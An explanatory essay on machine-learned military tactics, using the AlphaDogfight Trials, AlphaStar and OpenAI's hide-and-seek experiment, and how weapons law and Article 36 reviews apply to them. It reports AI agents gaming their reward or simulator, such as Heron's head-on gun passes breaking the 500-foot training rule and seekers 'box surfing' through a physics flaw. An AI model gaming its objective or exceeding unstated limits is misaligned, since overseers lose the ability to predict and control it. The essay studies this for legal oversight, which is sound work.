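# Checking learned military tactics against law and rules of engagement

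## How machines find tactics nobody designed, and which rules apply to them

Some military control software learns how to fight instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Its developers build a simulator, define success, and let the software practise, often against copies of itself, until it succeeds most of the time. The result is a learned controller, which is software, usually a neural network, that steers a vehicle or weapon and whose behaviour comes from training. Training can also produce a discovered tactic, a repeated pattern of behaviour that nobody specified and no lawyer read beforehand. An armed force that wants to use such a controller has to find out what it learned, then judge that behaviour against the law of armed conflict (the international rules on how war may be fought, also called international humanitarian law), national policy, and the orders the force gives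 its own members.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The standard example is a simulated air battle from August 2020. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had picked eight teams to build programs that could fly an F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament, and its program then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger was a recent graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts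 15 valid gun shots for the program and none for the pilot.

Fighter pilots had told researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered a rival program, that the way to win is to get behind the opponent and stay there. Heron's program instead won by facing its opponents and shooting, as GTRI (2020) noted afterwards. It flew straight at them, fired from the front and turned away late, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported that week. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organisers' own account, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) call these forward gun attacks key to Heron's success. They describe the fights against Banger as quick kills at the merge, the moment when two aircraft first pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, which the program also won.

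American pilots do not practise head-on gun attacks, because Air Force and Navy training rules forbid them. The rules also forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other in a mock dogfight. Banger said after the event that Heron's program was free of the habits that such rules build into a pilot. The program stayed within the physical limits of an F-16 but did not follow the Air Force's instructions, because nobody had required it to.

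The contest favored the AI in some ways. It received the exact position and speed of the opposing aircraft, while Banger had to search for the AI's aircraft through a low-resolution virtual-reality headset, as The Decoder pointed out. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the program at DARPA, said in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) that the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment".

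*AI Versus Ace*, a news summary from the week after the contest, gives the usual figure for Heron's training of four billion dogfights, equal to roughly 12 years of combat experience. Those numbers are inconsistent, because 12 years is about 380 million seconds, which leaves less than a tenth of a second for each dogfight. DIGIT reported "over 4 billion simulations", and most likely somebody counted single steps of the simulator, at around ten steps a second. Twelve years of continuous dogfighting is still far more than any human pilot gets.

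### Reward and policy

Heron used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the program receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward). The policy is the function that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards over a whole fight, usually written E[Σ γ^t · r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for tactics, so the program can learn any pattern of actions that raises the total.

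The details of the score therefore matter a great deal, and for the Trials they are public. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes them, along with the program that Lockheed Martin entered, which came second. The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, which rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the gun did no damage. The direction of the attack made no difference. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and dropping below an altitude of 1,000 feet as the two ways for an aircraft to lose, and do not include passing too close to the other aircraft.

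The score was therefore highest at exactly 500 feet, with no penalty for what happened in the second after that. A program that closes head-on at several hundred miles an hour to reach that maximum will very often end up inside 500 feet.

Lockheed Martin's program shows how the same mechanism works. An untrained program almost never points its nose at an enemy within range, so if it is rewarded only for hits, it learns almost nothing. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice known as reward shaping. Lockheed's team trained three policies with different shaped rewards, then trained a fourth network, a selector, to switch between them ten times a second. One policy, "control zone", was rewarded for sitting behind the opponent, as a pilot would, and penalized for getting too close while chasing. The other two were "shooters", whose reward depended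 on where their own nose pointed, on gun hits given and taken, and on staying above the altitude floor. It did not depend on which side of the enemy they were on, and it left out the penalty for getting too close. With this reward, the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

Because the engineers left an angle out of a formula, that program learned a head-on attack that nobody had designed. DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that shaped rewards are prone to encourage behaviour the designer did not intend. They preferred a curriculum of easier tasks leading up to the real one, which can make shaping unnecessary. Avoiding shaping removes one source of unintended behaviour, but it does not add any rule that the final score lacks.

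The altitude floor is also a safety rule, which the contest lowered from the 5,000 feet usual in real training to 1,000 feet. But the contest's designers built it into the simulator, so a program that broke it lost the fight. The early programs repeatedly flew into the ground, and most of them learned not to. The simulator didn't enforce the 500-foot separation rule in this way, and Heron's program broke it.

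### Self-play and AlphaStar's league

A program that practises only against fixed opponents learns to beat those opponents. In self-play, it practises against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. APL used self-play to build its strongest practice opponents for the Trials, without human input. The newest version of the agent fights frozen earlier versions from a store, while the training software tracks its share of wins. Once that share passes a set level, the software copies the agent into the store and training continues with the next version. The software picks opponents from the store at random, favouring stronger ones, and estimates their strength with Elo ratings, as used in chess.

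The frozen copies help keep the program from cycling through the same tactics. A program that trains only against its latest version can learn tactic B because B beats A, and then tactic C because C beats B. By then it can no longer counter A, which beats C.

DeepMind faced this problem on a large scale with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) describes the solution, a league of programs with different roles.

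DeepMind began the league by training a network to copy the moves in anonymised human games. According to DeepMind (2019), in the preliminary version of January 2019 this network alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which put it at around the "gold" level for a human player. DeepMind then used it as the starting point for three pools of learners, which KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes.

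The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. They trained against themselves and every frozen player in the league. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find and punish flaws in them, whether or not the same trick would work on anyone else. League exploiters trained against all the frozen players to find weaknesses the whole league shared. From time to time, each learner added a frozen copy of itself to the league for the main agents to train against. DeepMind could then reset an exploiter to the original human-imitating network so that it would look for a different flaw. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later attempt to reproduce the method with far less computing power, reports that DeepMind's league had twelve learners: three main agents, one for each of the game's races, each with one main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind's final agents ranked above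 99.8% of officially ranked human players, under restrictions that included a cap on how fast they could act.

AlphaStar's tactics therefore came partly from human players. DeepMind started every learner from human play, repeatedly returned the exploiters to it, and penalised the networks during reinforcement learning for straying far from the human games. Anyone tracing the origin of one of AlphaStar's openings could look for it in the replays of those games.

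Heron borrowed the league idea but, according to The Decoder, trained its program with reinforcement learning alone, without starting from human examples. It built more than 100 artificial pilots with different goals, network designs and control over the aircraft, and made another program fight each of them repeatedly. The developers wanted a pilot that had not specialised in one type of opponent. Because the training used no record of human dogfights, there is no such record to compare the head-on gun pass with.

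### Evolutionary search, and strategies that exploit the simulator

Evolutionary search, like reinforcement learning, can produce tactics that nobody wrote. The software keeps a population of candidate controllers and scores each one at the end of a fight, which is the only feedback it needs. It throws out the worst, makes new candidates by copying the best with random changes or by mixing parts of two good ones, and runs the next round. Nicholas Ernest and colleagues used this approach for ALPHA, an air-combat program that became known in 2016 and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in simulation.

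ALPHA's controller was a tree of fuzzy rules, which combine statements that can be partly true. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give an example of such a rule: if the enemy is in pursuit and close, perform a jink (a sudden evasive turn). A person can read a rule like that even if a search procedure picked the distance at which "close" begins.

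Both methods raise the score inside the simulator, and they will use the simulator's faults to do it. The best-known case is the hide-and-seek experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. They put two teams of simple figures into a simulated yard with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers could not move at the start, which gave the hiders some time to prepare.

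Over hundreds of millions of rounds of self-play, the teams developed a series of strategies and counter-strategies. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to push a ramp against the barricade and climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the round began. The researchers had expected roughly this much to be possible, but not the next move, in which seekers climbed on top of a box and rode it across the yard to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let a figure push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, and the box moved with it. The hiders responded by locking down all the boxes in advance. In other runs, hiders removed the ramps by forcing them through the walls of the play area.

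A reviewer has to work out whether a discovered tactic would work in the real world, as barricading a door would, or only in the simulator, like box surfing. The head-on gun pass seems to be a mixture. An F-16 could physically fly it, but the aim relied on perfect information. The Navy commander in The War Zone estimated that a head-on merge leaves about three seconds to find the range, aim, fire and avoid hitting the other aircraft, and rated it a low-probability shot for a human. Pilots in combat also have a reason to keep their distance, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because one who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose the engine. A simulator that scores hits by subtracting health points has no obvious way to represent that danger, so some of the tactic's success may have come from what the simulator left out.

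### Since 2020

Research on reinforcement learning for air combat has grown quickly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) counted papers with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title and found 3 from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. The Air Force has also taken machine-learning programs out of the simulator and flown them in a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a crewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

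The fights have also become more complicated. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, ten deal with combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fire missiles at opponents the pilot cannot see, and ten train teams of aircraft, in some cases alongside single ones. Eight are listed as using self-play. One research group has built a program that learns both what to do and when to make its next decision, and the group says the program covers a wider range of tactics than the classic manoeuvres pilots learn. More aircraft and longer ranges leave more room for tactics that nobody specified.

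The limits the survey reports bear directly on legal questions. Most of the simulators simplify sensors, and several give the program the enemy's position directly. Many of the fights have the same aircraft on both sides, and many studies assume that radio links between team members never fail. The missions in the table are combat, interception, strike, missile evasion and navigation, and none involves airliners, neutral aircraft or surrendering pilots. A program trained only in these simulations has never had to determine whether something it encounters is a target. Outsiders will also find such a program hard to check, because only six of the 22 studies come with public code.

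### Three layers of rule

People often say that Heron's program "broke the rules". Whether that matters depends on which rules they mean, because different rules have different authors and purposes.

The law of armed conflict comes from treaties and custom, and it binds states and the people who fight for them. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which also requires its parties to review new weapons (Article 36). The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles below as binding custom. It disagrees with other states over some of the details.

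Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

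Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions put the other two principles into practice. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep incidental harm low, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. The law also protects people who are out of the fight. For example, a pilot who parachutes from a crippled aircraft is not a lawful target during the descent.

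Rules of engagement are orders that a commander or government issues for a particular operation, setting out when, where, how and against whom units may use force. They can be stricter than the law but never looser. A government that fears escalation might forbid its pilots to fire first at aircraft that the law would allow them to attack, or require them to identify a target by eye when the law would accept a reliable radar identification. The Navy commander remarked that rules of engagement played no part in the Trials, and that their absence mattered.

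Training rules are meant to keep pilots alive during practice. In August 2020 the U.S. Air Force's rules were in *AFI11-214* (2020), since replaced by *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022). Under the 2020 text, aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart during air-to-air manoeuvring. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, and for bombers, tankers and some students. Attackers must also cease any gun attack from more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is nose to nose, and the rule covers gun attacks within 45 degrees of that.

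The simulated gun in the Trials worked only between 500 and 3,000 feet, entirely inside the 9,000-foot limit. Every nose-to-nose hit that Heron's program scored was therefore an attack that a pilot would have had to break off in training, even if the two aircraft then passed at a safe distance. The near-collisions were additional violations.

### Why the gun pass broke a training rule and not, on its face, the law

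The law of armed conflict sets no minimum distance between fighter aircraft and does not ban shooting from the front. In an armed conflict, an enemy fighter is clearly a military objective. The Trials took place in an otherwise empty sky, so there were no civilians to consider and nothing to confuse with the target. If the same fight happened in a war, over open sea, between two aircraft whose identity was beyond doubt, the gun pass would raise no evident problem of distinction, proportionality or precautions. It would be dangerous for whoever flew it, but the law leaves the armed force to decide whether to accept that risk.

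Training rules are also not meant to govern combat. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a text for student pilots, tells them to keep a 500-foot bubble around the aircraft at all times, but says this is a rule for training. It warns that a pilot who keeps 500 feet away when passing a real enemy head-on may fly into the line of fire if the enemy has forward-firing weapons. A controller that obeyed the training rule everywhere could therefore be less likely to survive in a war. Training rules also differ from the law of war in who can waive them. The Air Force's separation rule is coded "T-2", which means that one of its major commands can waive it, but no commander can waive the principle of distinction.

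This analysis applies to the gun pass as the Trials staged it, and small changes in the setting alter the answer. If two jets collide or break up over a city, the wreckage will fall on people, and an attacker who could expect that has to weigh it. Near an air route, a program that immediately turns towards the nearest aircraft and opens fire may be attacking an airliner. The fault is then the failure to identify the target, and distance hardly matters. If the other pilot has ejected, firing at the parachute on a second pass is unlawful.

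Outside an armed conflict, a learned tactic has to be checked against the orders that govern the mission. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter shadowing an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan collided with it. Neither side had fired, but the Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for eleven days. A government that sends aircraft on such missions has good reason to order a minimum distance, and a controller that habitually passes within 100 feet of another aircraft would then be breaking an operational order.

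So a breach of the 500-foot rule is weak evidence that a tactic is unlawful. It is better evidence that the program had not learned a limit that every human pilot would have known without being told. Pilots learn legal limits in the same way, from lectures, exercises and years of orders. There is no reason to expect a program that learned none of the safety habits to have learned the legal ones.

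### Reading a script and inferring a tactic

Armed forces have long used software that contains tactics, and for most of that time people could read those tactics as written rules. Gorton and colleagues describe the traditional process for simulated aircraft, in which developers interview experts, model what the experts know, and write the model out as rules. Some of APL's practice opponents in the Trials used rules of this kind. One would cut its speed sharply when it detected an enemy closing in from behind, so that the enemy overshot. A reviewer can read that rule, ask a pilot what it is for, and think of a case in which it would do harm. If the rule is unacceptable, a programmer can delete it and the reviewer can confirm that it is gone.

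A learned controller contains no such line. Each of the three policies in Lockheed Martin's program is a network with a single layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. Fifty times a second, it turns a list of numbers about two aircraft into commands for the control surfaces and the throttle. The head-on attack is spread over the connection weights. Gorton and colleagues write that the rationale for the actions is implicit in networks of this kind.

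Reading the reward function helps predict a program's tactics. Anybody who noticed that Lockheed's shooters earned nothing extra for being behind the enemy could have guessed that they would attack from the front. But a reward function shows what training pushed towards, not how the program gets there. Lockheed's selector also mixed the three policies into combinations that none of them contained alone. Against every opponent the combination won at least as often as the best single policy, and against many it won significantly more often.

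A reviewer can judge the controller only by its behaviour, which means watching it fight, noticing a pattern, guessing what triggers it, and testing the guess in new fights. When Lockheed checked its three policies, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few playbacks, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until the flying looked right. That may be enough for a contest. It would catch a habit that appears in most fights, but it could easily miss one that appears only when, say, the enemy is low, slow and near the edge of the map.

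Even a playback may not show what the program would do on another machine. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about a millionth. At 50 commands a second the differences added up, and the program lost some fights on one machine that it won on another. The team dealt with this by cutting off the trailing decimals. A reviewer who had watched only the recordings from the first machine would not have known about the problem.

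## When the law requires a review, and when it must be repeated

Most of the world's states are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The drafters left the key terms undefined, so it is unclear whether a "method of warfare" includes a tactic that a controller learned in training, or whether a retrained network counts as "new".

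### The duty and the states it binds

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). These states must review a new weapon once they pay a company or a university to research it, because that counts as "studying" the weapon. A light review is enough at that stage, but development usually requires a closer one. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded.

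For a learned controller, this means legal review should begin while the engineers are still choosing the reward. It also means an air force buying a trained network cannot simply rely on the seller's assurances about how it behaves in combat, even though the seller may hold most of the evidence. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja report in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that contracts and trade secrets can hinder companies from sharing such data with governments.

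Each state decides how to carry out its reviews. During negotiations on the protocol, some governments proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the proposal got too little support. A state can assign reviews to a standing committee, a single official, or in principle a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could properly review a complex AI system, because the engineers who understand it are elsewhere.

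Few states seem to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to do so, which would be at most about one in nine of the treaty's parties. A reader's comment on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the number as 19. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so the count may miss some countries, but secrecy probably doesn't explain much of a gap that wide.

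The United States and Israel carry out reviews although neither is a party to the protocol, and Buchan knows of no other non-party that does. The United States does so as national policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls legal review the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but it has not accepted an obligation to conduct reviews either.

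Those statements matter because a treaty binds only its parties, while custom binds states in general. Custom is hard to show here. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, so few remain outside it whose conduct could show that they feel bound anyway. The two non-parties that do conduct reviews haven't accepted that they must, and most parties appear to ignore the rule.

Buchan argues that Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, partly fills this gap. On Buchan's reading, a state can hardly meet that obligation if it fields weapons without checking them first. This duty would bind the United States and Israel, but it is narrower than Article 36. It would require a check only before fielding and only against the law of armed conflict, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon onwards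 and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

### Whether a tactic is a method of warfare

In the usual vocabulary, a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A means of warfare is equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects what a force can do on the offensive, such as software that helps to pick targets. A method of warfare is the way a force uses either. On a plain reading, a tactic is a method, so Heron's head-on gun pass should be reviewed before any air force adopts it.

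Buchan rejects the plain reading and, following a 2017 working paper by the Netherlands and Switzerland, treats a method as the "structural" use of a weapon. This excludes the specific tactics, techniques and procedures that armed forces use on the battlefield. On this view, high-altitude bombing and sending swarms of AI-enabled drones to attack targets are methods, but the way one drone in the swarm dodges on its approach would not be.

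The exclusion makes sense when people do the fighting. Soldiers improvise all the time, and no ministry could review every ambush. Such reviews are also hardly needed, because the person who plans an ambush has had some training in the law, answers to a commander, and can go to prison for a war crime.

A discovered tactic has no author of that kind. Training puts it into the software before the battle, every copy of the software contains it, and it will appear whenever the triggering situation arises. In this it resembles high-altitude bombing more than a pilot's improvisation. Buchan's exclusion concerns what "members of the armed forces" do, so a lawyer could accept it and still argue that a tactic built into a whole fleet is structural.

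That argument seems right for a tactic as common as the head-on gun pass, which decided most of Heron's fights. It is much weaker for something the controller does once in a thousand engagements. Nobody would naturally call that a structural use, yet a lawyer would want to know about a rare and strange reaction. Any frequency threshold would also be arbitrary.

The United States avoids the question because its review requirement is narrower. It covers "weapons or weapons systems", so neither means nor methods of warfare get a legal review of their own. A separate Pentagon directive on autonomy, 3000.09, does require additional approvals for some autonomous weapons.

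Suppose an air force installs a learned controller in a fighter it already flies. Its lawyers approved the gun decades ago, and nobody disputes that shooting at enemy aircraft is a lawful method. If the lawyers stop there, they won't have examined what is new, including the range at which the controller opens fire, how long it observes an aircraft before deciding that it is hostile, and whether it turns back to attack a pilot who has already ejected.

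### The learned policy as part of the weapon

A good reply is that the learned policy is part of the weapon, so a review of the weapon covers the policy and its tactics, whatever "method" means.

Following the Dutch and Swiss paper, Buchan tests whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon, as a targeting sensor built into a missile system is. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain between identifying an incoming rocket and engaging it. A learned controller that finds an aircraft, chooses to attack it and fires the gun is clearly an integral element, because without it there is no autonomous weapon to review.

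The reply is weaker when the software flies the aircraft and a human fires the weapons. Buchan says that AI that military aircraft use for navigation is not a means of warfare. Manoeuvring into a firing position is surely more than navigation, and a reviewer could reasonably call the software a means of warfare because it directly affects the aircraft's ability to attack. But this argument supports a review only in states that review means of warfare, and the United States does not.

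Buchan quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that defines a weapon system as only the weapon and those operating components that directly injure or damage, such as projectiles and mines. Read literally, this would exclude the software even in a fully autonomous weapon, since the bullet does the injuring. It would be odd for a reviewer to apply it that way now, because the people who wrote it plainly weren't thinking of software that decides when to fire.

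A more serious difficulty is that, even when everyone agrees that the policy is part of the weapon, a lawyer can review the whole weapon and approve it in good faith without learning of a tactic it can use. An Article 36 review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. For a rifle, the designers and training manuals establish what use is expected. But nobody expects a tactic that nobody has seen, so the review can miss it, even though a learned controller will perform it as readily as any other.

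So the reply closes most of the legal gap, but some evidence is still missing. Buchan raises a related worry that a system might have an excellent test record of telling combatants from civilians, but if nobody can explain technically how it does so, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Buchan would make technical experts responsible for satisfying the reviewer that a system is predictable, explainable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, insist on direct human control, or refuse approval.

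Goussac and Liivoja favour what the Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland calls a functional approach over arguing about labels. Reviewers list what the software does, ask which of those functions international law regulates, and check that the software can comply. For a dogfighting controller, the law regulates choosing a target and deciding to fire, but mostly not managing fuel in a long turn. Reviewers would therefore examine the head-on gun pass if it affects whom the aircraft shoots or what else it hits, whether or not it is a "method". This is probably more than Article 36 strictly requires of every state, but states may do more than the minimum, and it is hard to see a better starting point for learned controllers.

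### Why reviewers must apply targeting law

In an ordinary weapon review, reviewers examine the weapon itself. They check whether a treaty or customary law specifically bans it, as with poison, and then whether it breaks a general rule, such as those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot be aimed at a military objective. They mostly do not assess distinction, proportionality and precautions in a particular attack, because those rules apply to the people who plan and carry out attacks. For example, the person holding a rifle decides whether to shoot a soldier or a civilian.

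When software selects targets, the system under review makes part of the targeting decision. If the reviewer sets targeting law aside as usual, nobody will have applied it to the software's choices before the first shot. The review must therefore establish whether the force can comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when it relies on the system as planned.

Reviewers then need a standard, and there isn't a single one even for human attackers. The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. At least two states use "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement, and the San Remo handbook on rules of engagement offers identification by eye or by certain technical means. None of these is easy to apply to a network that produces numbers. Some lawyers would require the machine to do at least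 as well as a trained human operator. Others would set the required reliability according to the consequences of failure. The reviewing state chooses the standard, so two states could get the same test results for the same controller and reach opposite verdicts.

A list of 16 concerns for AI reviews, published on the ICRC's blog, includes "normative inversion", which applies closely to programs like Heron's. The law presumes that a person is a civilian until there is reason to think otherwise, but software can end up treating everyone as a target until something rules them out. Heron's program encountered only enemies, so nothing required it to learn to check whether someone was a civilian. A reviewer who examined only the gun would miss this problem.

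A review can approve a weapon with conditions. Australia's reviewers, for example, can find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations", and Buchan wants such conditions included in the rules of engagement. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in suitable conditions.

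Commanders can read a weather forecast, but the vehicle may set its own speed. If it has learned in training that charging at the enemy wins more fights, it will leave the approved conditions by itself, and a commander who followed every item on the checklist will have had no warning. A reviewer has to know something about a controller's tactics before writing conditions for it, or the conditions may assume behaviour that the controller doesn't have.

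### Learning that stops and learning that continues

The discussion so far has assumed a policy that does not change. In most training, the developers run the learning process, freeze the network and install the frozen copy, which engineers call offline learning. Reviewing a frozen network is hard, but its behaviour is already fixed, so test findings should still be true months later.

In online learning, the system keeps changing while it is in use. How it will behave six months after a review depends on what happens in the meantime, including what the enemy does. For a single review before fielding to be enough, the reviewer would have to foresee everything relevant that the system might encounter and everything it might learn. That is probably impossible except for systems that can learn very little.

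Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after the system has entered service. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful attacks, and a review in June that discovers an unlawful habit the system acquired in April comes too late for the people harmed in between. One answer in the legal literature is to accept repeated reviews only if each one, including the first, covers the system's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review.

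Let π be the policy on the day of the review, and let R(π, T) be the set of policies that learning could reach within a time T. If the next review is T away, the condition requires the reviewer to be satisfied with everything in R(π, T), not just π. The state can shrink that set by reviewing more often, which shortens T, or by restricting what learning may change. If only the aiming correction can vary, and only within fixed bounds, the set is small enough for engineers to test. But if every weight in the network can change, nobody can say what is in the set, and reviewing every week instead of every month won't help much. Meeting the condition with a capable system therefore mostly means restricting what learning may change.

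The same argument offers a way to decide when learning calls for an extra review. It distinguishes optimising, which means getting better at a fixed goal, from modifying, which goes further. A system built to find and shoot targets would be optimising if it learned to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, because it would be doing the same job better.

A fixed goal is not enough on its own to exempt a discovered tactic from review. The reward in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment never changed, and the seekers still learned to ride on boxes. Every discovered tactic is an improvement towards a fixed goal in a simulator, so if a fixed goal were enough, no discovered tactic would ever be reviewed.

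The proposal meets this by defining optimising to include only improvements that do not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. The find-and-shoot system, for example, may not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than its original review assumed, even if that would destroy more targets. If learning creates a different type of risk for civilians, or more of the same type, people must review the system again. A system may learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but it may not learn to bypass a limit on the use of force.

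This is a sensible line, but it is hard to apply. Finding out whether the legal risk has gone up means measuring it, which is a large part of a review. There may also be too many weapons to review, because a hundred aircraft that each learn from their own fights may become a hundred slightly different weapons, some in places no reviewer can reach. Researchers are working on systems that report their own changes so that people know when to look, but lawyers would first have to define a legally significant change. The ICRC blog's list includes thresholds for additional review and limits on "improvisation", though only as things reviewers might consider. Its author expressly takes no position on whether international law requires any of them.

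Governments have considered a blunter rule. In December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) was working from a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). Under that draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it explicitly mentions real-time machine learning. These parameters presumably include the area, duration and types of target. A system could respect all of them and still learn a new way of attacking inside the approved area, so the rule would stop some dangerous learning but would not restrict most tactics.

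### What makes a weapon new again

A weapon with a frozen network also changes when its developers replace the network with a better one. Article 36 covers only "new" weapons. The states that conduct reviews generally accept that a modified weapon can be new, but they differ over how much modification it takes.

Under Buchan's test, a state must repeat a review only if it makes a material change to the weapon, which depends on the facts of each case. If a state alters software that defends its own computer networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks, the change is material. Making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter so that it burns less fuel is not a material change, because the drone still does what it did before. Buchan therefore concludes that a state need not keep an AI-enabled weapon under continuous review while it is in service.

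By contrast, Australia's Department of Defence announced in its 2024 guide to legal reviews that it would extend the review of autonomous weapons to cover each weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". The British position sounds almost as broad, since the Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. The December 2025 draft from Geneva is closer to Buchan's position. It provides for a new review when changes have a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

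Buchan's interpretation of "new" seems the more natural, since it would be strange to call a weapon new every day. But in Buchan's examples, such as making a drone lighter, anyone can tell from a description of the change what kind of change it is, which isn't true of changes to a learned controller. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look to the review of cyber weapons for guidance on timing because those weapons also evolve, but a programmer can usually say what a cyber weapon's new code is for.

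### A retrained network in an unchanged aircraft

Suppose an uncrewed fighter has passed its review, and six months later the enemy has a better missile. The developer adds the missile to the simulator, trains the controller for a few more weeks, and delivers a new network. The airframe, gun, radar and list of permitted targets are unchanged, and the developer reports that the new version wins 8% more of its fights.

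The update may be material under Buchan's test even though the aircraft's job is still to fight enemy aircraft. In that respect it resembles the lighter drone, but nearly every weight in the network may have changed, and so may the way the aircraft fights. It might now turn away a little earlier when a missile approaches. Or it might have learned that the new missile is least dangerous to an aircraft that attacks at once, and now fire after two seconds of radar contact instead of six. The second change is surely material, because it leaves much less time to find out what the aircraft is shooting at. The developer's note would be the same for either change.

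To apply the material-change test properly, the air force has to run the old and new networks through the same situations and compare their behavior. The comparison should include how long each network observes a target before firing, how close it comes to other aircraft, what it does near an airliner, and whether it breaks off when it should. A higher win rate doesn't show whether the change is material. The air force has to repeat the comparison after every retraining because it can't know beforehand which ones will matter.

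Under Australia's approach, review continues while a system is in service, so it covers the new network without anyone having to argue about whether the change is material. But lawyers then have to deal with every update, and developers who retrain weekly will not want to wait for them. Goussac and Liivoja point out that militaries increasingly buy AI the way they buy a service, with constant revisions, and that this fits badly with a review designed for a one-time purchase. A state that promises to review everything may also do those reviews badly.

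The two approaches are closer in practice than on paper because both depend on the same comparison of old and new behaviour. They differ when that comparison is inconclusive or nobody has made one. In those cases, Buchan's test leaves the old approval in force, while Australia's whole-life review leaves the new network unapproved. Buchan's default is fine for a fuel tank, but the Australian default is safer for a network whose tactics can change without anyone intending it. A state could reduce the burden by letting engineers clear an update when the comparison shows no legally relevant difference.

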